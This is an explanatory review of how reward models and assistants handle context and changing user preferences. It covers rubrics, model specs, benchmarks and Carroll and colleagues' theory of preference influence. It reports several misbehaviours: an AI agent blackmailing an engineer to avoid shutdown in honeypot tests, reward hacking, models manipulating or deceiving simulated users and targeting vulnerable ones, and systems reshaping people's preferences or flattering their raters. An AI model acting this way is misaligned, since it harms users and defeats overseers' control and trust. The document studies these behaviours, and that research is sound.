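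Their solution stores the history inside the network. A small part of the reward model's internal numbers, the *fast weights*, changes for each user. Every past comparison changes them by:

change = step size × direction of higher reward × (pattern of the chosen answer − pattern of the rejected answer)

The "patterns" are the network's internal representations of the two answers. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the change, so the update depends on which answer the user preferred. The program makes these updates as it reads through the history once, without the usual slow retraining. The method was up to 5.85 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier ones.

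Swapping is also useful for testing models that judge images. *DyCoRM* (2026) describes a benchmark that prioritizes pairs of images whose ranking changes with the chosen criterion. A model that ranks each pair the same way under every criterion must get some of these wrong.

Assistants that remember what their users like can fail in a different way. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) built 1,227 pairs of situations in which a remembered preference stays true but should guide the answer in only one. In one example, a user at a market asks which coffee to buy, and the assistant remembers that they insist on hand-poured, single-origin coffee. That preference should guide the answer in the first situation, where the user has plenty of credit, but not in the second, where they can afford only coffee from the self-service urn.

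The researchers tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. When the models had to choose from four ready-made replies, they got both situations right in 23.6% to 66.4% of pairs, compared with 12.5% for random choice. When they wrote their own replies, both were appropriate in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs. In 71% to 92% of pairs, the models applied the preference in both situations. In the coffee example, Claude Opus 5 chose the urn from the ready-made replies. When it composed its own reply, it wrote that the user should skip the urn and visit another shop later.

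Some coffee drinkers would welcome that advice, so the low scores depend partly on how the benchmark labels the cases where a preference should be set aside. Those labels seem to match ordinary judgement. Two people who checked a revised sample of 200 pairs agreed 99.25% of the time about where the preference applied. However, another language model graded the written replies, and even implicit reliance on the preference counted as using it.

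PairPref tests assistants, not reward models, but choosing among ready-made replies is close to what a reward model does. Lu and colleagues found that even on pairs where a model had chosen correctly both times, it applied the preference in both situations at least 71.8% of the time when writing its own replies. So a reward model that recognises the better answer in each context would be a good start, but developers would still have to train the assistant to produce it.

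### Criteria written for each case

Instead of giving a reward model the context and hoping that it responds, developers can spell out what the context requires. A *rubric*, as *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines it, is a set of criteria for judging answers to a given prompt. Rubrics are popular for tasks where, as *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) explains, there is no single correct answer for a program to check. A language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The simplest reward, which *RubricArmor* (2026) uses, is the share of criteria met:

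reward = number of criteria met / number of criteria

Suppose a 40-year-old asks for a plan to take up running. The rubric has four criteria, and an answer that meets three of them scores 0.75. If the user were 60, a stricter criterion about building up slowly might replace one of those three. The same answer would then meet only two criteria and score 0.5.

This resembles calibrated features, because the formula stays the same while the things it measures change with the context. But it represents the person's priorities more crudely. With equal weights, leaving out a safety warning lowers the score as much as leaving out a heading, and safety can make up half of the score only if half of the criteria are about safety.

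*MetaRubric* (2026) identifies which facts matter by changing one fact in a prompt, such as the user's age from 40 to 60, and keeping everything else the same. Requirements that differ between the two versions must depend on age. The method then gives credit for a criterion only if the answer covers and supports it. As a separate check, a small language model takes a multiple-choice quiz on the relevant facts with only the answer as input, so it can pass only if the answer contains those facts.

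*Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) starts with a criterion and looks for contexts where it matters. A language model writes prompts to which the criterion might apply, and several models answer them. Two judges score the answers, but only one is given the criterion. If this makes no real difference for a prompt, the method drops that prompt. A second check asks whether the criterion explains why one answer beat another. Without this check, an answer that won because it was better written might end up in the data as an example of, say, caution.

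Training on explicit criteria doesn't necessarily improve what matters most. *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts, with an average of 7.44 expert-written criteria each, and trained a small language model on four-fifths of the prompts. The average score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. Style, phrasing and format improved most, while the model still failed some criteria about content and facts. An equal-weight reward counts both kinds of improvement the same. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) addresses the more serious version of this problem, *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to raise its score without giving better answers.

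### Principles meant to hold everywhere

Nobody can write a rubric for every conversation in advance, so companies have also written general principles. These stay the same, and the model infers what they require in each case. The principles serve as high-level preferences, but they are stated in words and mostly have no numerical weights.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, has moved in this direction. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) reorganises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It says that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can judge well "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The new version also drops much of the old guidance on style. According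 to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people want.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts. According to his summary of the guidance on context, a model should use what it knows about a user but should not overgeneralise from it or let it override the details of a request. This is very close to what the assistants in PairPref failed to do.

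The Spec also limits how far a model may go in guessing unstated context. Following instructions only literally is of little use in cases the user did not foresee, but a model that privately decides what somebody "really" wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. In the Spec's example, a user may later regret sending an angry email. The model can mention that possibility, but it should not treat its prediction of regret as a decision the user has already made. In the two-step approach, this means the model may tell the user which context it has inferred so that the user can correct it.

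Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples are too easy because every consideration in them points to the same answer. This matters for learning as well as for readers. If one route past the stove were both safer and faster, we couldn't learn from a person's choosing it how they weigh safety against speed. Similarly, an example where honesty and care agree can't show a model what to do when they conflict.

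Anthropic takes a similar approach with its Claude models, aiming to give them values they can apply in context. Anthropic concedes in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude may not always live up to its ideals. OpenAI likewise acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). The documents are therefore evidence of what the companies want, and only experiments can show whether training on principles works.

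### Do principles carry over to new situations?

The most detailed experiments are in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which measured how often models misbehaved in *honeypots*, fictional scenarios that tempt an AI agent to reach its goal by unethical means. In one, the agent can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, different kinds of extra training and averaged its rate of misconduct over three honeypots.

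| Extra training | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenes in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenes in which it also reasons about its values | about 3% |
| The same kind of scenes, with about three times as much data | about 1% |
| Conversations advising users who face a dilemma | about 1% |

In the conversations in the last row, the assistant only advised a user who faced a dilemma, whereas in the honeypot tests the model itself had to act. These conversations still worked as well as the larger set of lookalike scenes, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the advice was crucial. Before training, a Claude model had rewritten each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and without that step the rate of misconduct was 19%.

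Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrating the behaviour alone. The amount of data doesn't seem to explain the difference, since comparisons with equal numbers of transcripts gave similar results. But responses that include reasons may be better in other ways too, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of the reasons.

Training on text about the principles also helped. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few if any of the stories resembled the test. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefit of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

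Training on scenes resembling the honeypots lowered misconduct in the honeypots but not in separate audits covering other kinds of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenes, hardly ever resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

A less favourable assessment came from the same company seven months later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update is a research team's explanation of its priorities, not an experiment, so it gives no rate to compare with the 22% and the 1%. However, Lindsey draws on experience with later models, while Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with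 older ones and warn that their methods may become less effective as models grow more capable.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Training on the lookalike scenes changed behaviour only in a narrow context, while training on the advice and the documents changed it more broadly, at least on three honeypots and an audit. Neither account establishes how often a developer who writes a new principle should expect the better result.

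The honeypots have a more basic limitation as a test of how reward models handle context, because the right decision in all of them is to refrain. They measure whether good behaviour stays the same when the surroundings change, as a robot should avoid swinging its arm into a person in any kitchen. They don't cover cases like the stove, where the right behaviour changes with the context although the principle behind it stays the same.

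Another experiment by Kutasov and colleagues comes closer. They kept users' harmful requests the same but varied the context, adding descriptions of tools the model didn't need and more elaborate background instructions, some of which tried to describe circumstances in which helping would be acceptable. With these changes, misconduct in the honeypots fell faster during training. The variety probably made it harder for the model to tie good behaviour to one type of conversation, but the experiment still rewarded only restraint.

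Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) analysed 300,000 real conversations to measure how the values Claude expresses vary. A difference between two languages could mean that the model adapts its answers to the people it is talking to, or that training worked better in one language than in the other, and the measurements do not show which explanation is right.

A direct test would apply the preference-reversal idea to principles. For example, if the principle is that a hospital's assistant should protect patients' privacy, the test could include requests for the same patient's list of medicines from a paramedic treating the patient and from the patient's employer. The assistant should answer the paramedic and refuse the employer. The test needs both requests because an assistant that refused everyone would get a perfect score if only employers asked.

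## What if the person's preferences change, and not only the circumstances?

A thermometer can solve the stove problem because the owner's wishes about hot and cold stoves do not conflict. Alice, however, first tells her AI assistant to refuse if she asks for unhealthy food, then later asks it to order some. These requests conflict, and recording her state of mind would not determine which one the assistant should obey.

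### Preferences that a system can change

To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues define a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function. Theirs has a family of them, one for each state of mind the person could be in, which they write as θ. It covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current reward learning can't reliably separate these. Each action can change θ as well as the outside world:

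(situation now, θ now, action) → (next situation, next θ)

A person can judge any action from each state of mind, including actions taken while they are in a different one. The same action can therefore have several scores.

A problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to every state of mind the person could reach. Preferences can change without making a problem ambiguous. Suppose a kitchen robot's owner raises their weight on stove distance from 5 to 7 and keeps their weight on efficiency at 5. When the stove is hot, the far route scores 1 point higher than the near route before the change and 2.2 points higher after it, so the robot doesn't have to choose between the owner's earlier and later preferences. If the weight on distance fell to 2 instead, the near route would score 0.8 points higher, and the robot would have to choose.

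If engineers made θ an input to one fixed reward function, the most natural version would score each moment by the person's state of mind at that moment. The person's current preferences would then always take priority over their past and future ones, which is only one of several ways to handle changing preferences.

Current reward models also respond inconsistently to descriptions of a user's psychological state. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) reports a test in which three reward models scored identical answers alongside different descriptions of this kind. One model rewarded the psychological description and the other two penalised it. A distressed user may well need a different answer from a calm one, so some variation in scores could be justified, but the scores did not even shift in the same direction across models.

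### When changing the person pays

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. The two Bobs score the system's actions like this:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original outlook | +10 | −100 |
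| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

The original Bob would never want to see this material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, whereas the converted Bob would always want to see it. No policy is best for both, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the system maximises Bob's total approval, where Bob judges each step by the preferences he has at that step. The first conspiracy video scores −100 but converts him, so every later one scores +100.

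| Number of steps | Total if the system does nothing | Total if it always shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From the third step onwards, converting Bob gives the higher total. A stronger initial objection would only delay this, and even if the first video scored −10,000, converting him would still give the higher total from the 113th step. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two possible reward functions and a change that cannot be undone. If long-run average approval can be higher after the change than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do best by causing the change.

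They call this an *incentive for influence*, meaning that every optimal policy makes the person's preferences develop differently from how they would if the system did nothing. The definition includes side effects, so a system can have this incentive without representing Bob's mind or aiming to change it.

One objection is that the scores must be wrong, because if becoming a conspiracy theorist were really so bad, the original Bob would give it a score low enough to outweigh all the later approval. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither Bob would have a reason to stop adjusting them. Adding up the scores also assumes that a point from one Bob is worth as much as a point from the other, which philosophers and economists dispute.

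Some experimental evidence shows that training can produce this kind of behaviour. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to maximise positive feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. This is better evidence that models exploit feedback than that they reshape preferences, because the users were simulated and a model can get a thumbs-up without changing what anyone wants in the long term.

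### When a fixed reward locks preferences in

The obvious alternative is to learn Bob's reward only once, at the start. If he has his original outlook then, the system leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the engineers collect their data, the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he later returns to his original outlook by chance, the system will convert him again, because the fixed reward still scores that at +100. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Periodic retraining may not help, since the converted Bob will ask for more conspiracy theories each time.

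A fixed reward can also push people away from the preferences it records. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A system that maximises his initial reward encourages him to become one. He then hates the life and scores it at −10 per step, but the system keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would approve.

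If a reward model tracks a person's current preferences and the system plans for future approval, the model can reward the system for changing those preferences. For example, if the kitchen robot passed the hot stove slightly closer each week, its owner might get used to this and start to approve of routes they would once have rejected. But a reward model that never updates ignores people who have changed their minds for good reasons.

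Updating the reward is less risky if the robot plans each movement using only the owner's present weights, because it then gains nothing from the owner's future approval. Carroll and colleagues work out that such a planner would leave the original Bob alone and stop encouraging Derek once he is unhappy, but would keep feeding conspiracy theories to a Bob who already believes them.

### Eight answers to whose judgement counts

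Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. In the table, Bob starts with his original outlook, and the system plans at least three steps ahead except under the myopic objective.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converted | Rewards changing people so that they approve more |
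| Final reward | The person at the end | Converted | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Left alone | Locks in early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Left alone | Can still push Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | Left alone | Rules out helpful influence |
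| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Left alone | Permits influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | One state of mind that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Someone has to justify the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach | Left alone | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward is the most permissive objective. Even with a single step, it favours converting Bob, because once converted he scores the video at +100. Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles this objective, since people judge answers after reading them. A model can then get better ratings by flattering its judges or hiding information from them.

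A system that looks only one step ahead avoids Bob's conversion but not clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the user trust the recommendations less later. A system with a longer horizon would take that loss of trust into account, which is one reason YouTube explored planning further ahead. But a longer horizon can also make slower forms of influence worthwhile for the system, such as encouraging addictive habits.

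ParetoUD, short for Pareto unambiguous desirability, takes the opposite approach to final reward. A policy qualifies only if every state of mind the person could reach rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. The system then picks a qualifying policy that can't be improved for one state of mind without becoming worse for another. In Bob's case, doing nothing already gives his original self the highest possible score, so no other policy qualifies. It can also be unclear what "doing nothing" means for a recommender that has to show something. In the clickbait example, the researchers had to count ordinary news as doing nothing, which they admit was somewhat arbitrary.

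Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once energised, she scores it at +100 and wants to be nudged even at times when she is tired. Many people who would protect Bob from conversion would be glad to see Diana nudged. Any rule that uses only the scores and the effects of actions must treat the two cases alike, so by those people's standards it gets at least one of them wrong.

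Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that systems will influence people and propose limits on that influence. In their sketch, the system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to constraints. One limits conflict between the person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Another limits how much the person, looking back, would reject what happened. This would let the trainer nudge Diana if she later endorsed it.

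But the person looking back is the final self, whom the system may have changed. A fully converted Bob would endorse his conversion, so that constraint alone would not protect him. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and safeguards for accurate beliefs, and Bob's protection would have to come mostly from these. Designers would still have to decide what counts as manipulation and how much conflict to tolerate.

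### Giving recent answers more weight

Most work on changing preferences sets aside the question of who has authority and tries to estimate what people want now. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They allow the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula to change over time, then multiply the penalty for each comparison by:

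weight = γ^(T − t − 1)

Here T is the present time step, t is when the person made the comparison, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, a comparison from the latest step has a weight of 1, and one from 49 steps earlier has a weight of about 0.08.

Suppose the kitchen robot's owner answers one question a day for 100 days, choosing the near route on the first 80 and the far route on the last 20. An ordinary fit gives the owner a 20% chance of choosing the far route, so the robot takes the near one. With γ at 0.95, the last 20 answers carry about 65% of the total weight, and the robot switches to the far route.

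The method needs a date for every comparison. Its theoretical guarantee also assumes that there are enough comparisons from every period and that the engineers know an upper limit on how much preferences have changed in total. They don't need to know whether the change was sudden or gradual. The guarantee is weaker than the usual one for stable preferences, because engineers need about 16 times as much data, instead of four times as much, to halve the bound on the loss in reward.

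Son and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 with simulated changes. In one test, a first reward model labelled the older comparisons and a second labelled the newer ones. When the change was recent and affected most of the labels, the weighted method was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than standard training. When nothing had changed, the two performed equally well. In another test, answers to opinion questions shifted gradually from those typical of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Standard training reached about 55% accuracy and the weighted method more than 60%. Adding the time step to the prompt made little difference.

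Performance in real use may be somewhat worse than these results. In one set of experiments, the researchers chose γ with a formula that included the date of the change, which engineers would not normally know. γ may not need to be exact, though, since in a simpler simulation the final accuracy was stable for values from 0.5 to 0.9.

Son and colleagues place their method closest to privileged and initial reward, in the terms used by Carroll and colleagues. The method treats present preferences as the ones that matter, and the model stays fixed once deployed. The training gives the model no incentive to change future preferences, but it also can't be used to detect whether an earlier system caused a past change. If a recommender converted Bob last year, his original objections would be among the first answers to lose weight.

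### Has the person changed, or only the situation?

If the owner's preferences never changed and the stove was on for the last 20 of the 100 days, the weighted method would still take the far route on day 101, even past a cold stove. Weighting recent answers heavily could cause harm even with the stove's heat recorded. If the stove was last hot 50 days ago, the robot would nearly ignore the answers from when it was hot, which are the ones it most needs the next time the stove is hot.

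*EXACT* (2026) analyses the case where the person stays the same and only the topic changes. Combining all of a user's past choices gives a biased estimate for some topics, and retrieving choices made in similar contexts reduces the bias. Choosing by context can conflict with giving recent choices more weight. If the stove is hot today, last month's answer about a hot stove is more useful than yesterday's answer about a cold one, unless the owner has changed their mind since.

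*WASP* (2026) reports that the latest part of a user's history predicted their next responses best on two datasets. On one of them, using the oldest part was slightly worse than using no history at all. Results like these don't show whether the users' tastes changed or their latest activity just had more in common with what they did next.

Several systems look for repeated evidence that a preference has changed. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) treats an isolated contradiction as noise and a repeated pattern as a possible change in what the user wants. *PaperFlow* (2026), which recommends research papers, requires sustained evidence in one direction and limits how far each update can move a topic's weight. If the limit were 0.05, raising a weight from 0.2 to 0.6 would take at least eight updates. This protects against a stray click, but a lasting change in circumstances, such as a stove that stays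 on for three weeks, can also produce sustained evidence in one direction.

Preferences that switch back and forth are a better clue that the context is responsible. *MEMOIR* (2026) hypothesises that its way of tracking change suits people whose preferences move steadily in one direction, and may be useless or harmful for people whose preferences alternate. In the kitchen, if the owner's preferences alternated with the stove's temperature, that would be strong evidence that the underlying wish was stable.

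People sometimes say whether a change is temporary or lasting. *TellOnce* (2026), a system for coding assistants, treats "for this refactor only, add no dependencies" as temporary and "from now on, be more detailed" as lasting. *CarryOn* (2026) makes a similar distinction for a robot assistant. It stores lasting preferences in memory, keeps temporary instructions within the current conversation, and updates its record of the scene separately. If somebody moves a cup, the robot updates the cup's location without changing the user's stored preferences.

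People often mention a change in their lives without saying whether their preferences have changed too. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants rated six preferences that a planned event might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the 470 events analysed, between two and five of the ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement may be due to people filling in surveys inconsistently. A life event is therefore a reason to check whether a preference has changed, but not enough to assume that it has.

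The researchers used these figures to simulate users with six months of conversations. In these conversations, a life event changes a preference, and the user mentions the event without stating the new preference. All 25 models chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had got wrong without seeing the history. Giving two of the newest models only the relevant conversations did not help, but adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 percentage points. Those two models could evidently use the new preference once they knew it, but they struggled to infer it.

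When the evidence is unclear, the assistant can ask. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) showed people 500 conversations and asked which kind of reply they preferred. When a preference was well established, people chose a reply that acted directly on it 90.4% of the time. This fell to 8.5% when a shift in context had made the preference uncertain, and most people then wanted the assistant to ask a question, confirm the preference or offer options. Even after new evidence had overturned the preference, people chose a reply that simply adopted the new one only 26.2% of the time.

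The eight language models tested did not adapt enough. Their replies took an acceptable approach 83% of the time for established preferences, 37% for uncertain ones and 48% for revised ones. When choosing from ready-made replies instead, the models scored 82% for uncertain preferences and 84% for revised ones. Lu and colleagues found a similar gap in PairPref, where the preference stayed valid and only the situation changed.

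Asking Alice what she wants now would not resolve her case, however, because she would confirm that she wants the fast food. When she first asked the assistant to refuse such requests, it could have asked what to do if she later changed her mind.
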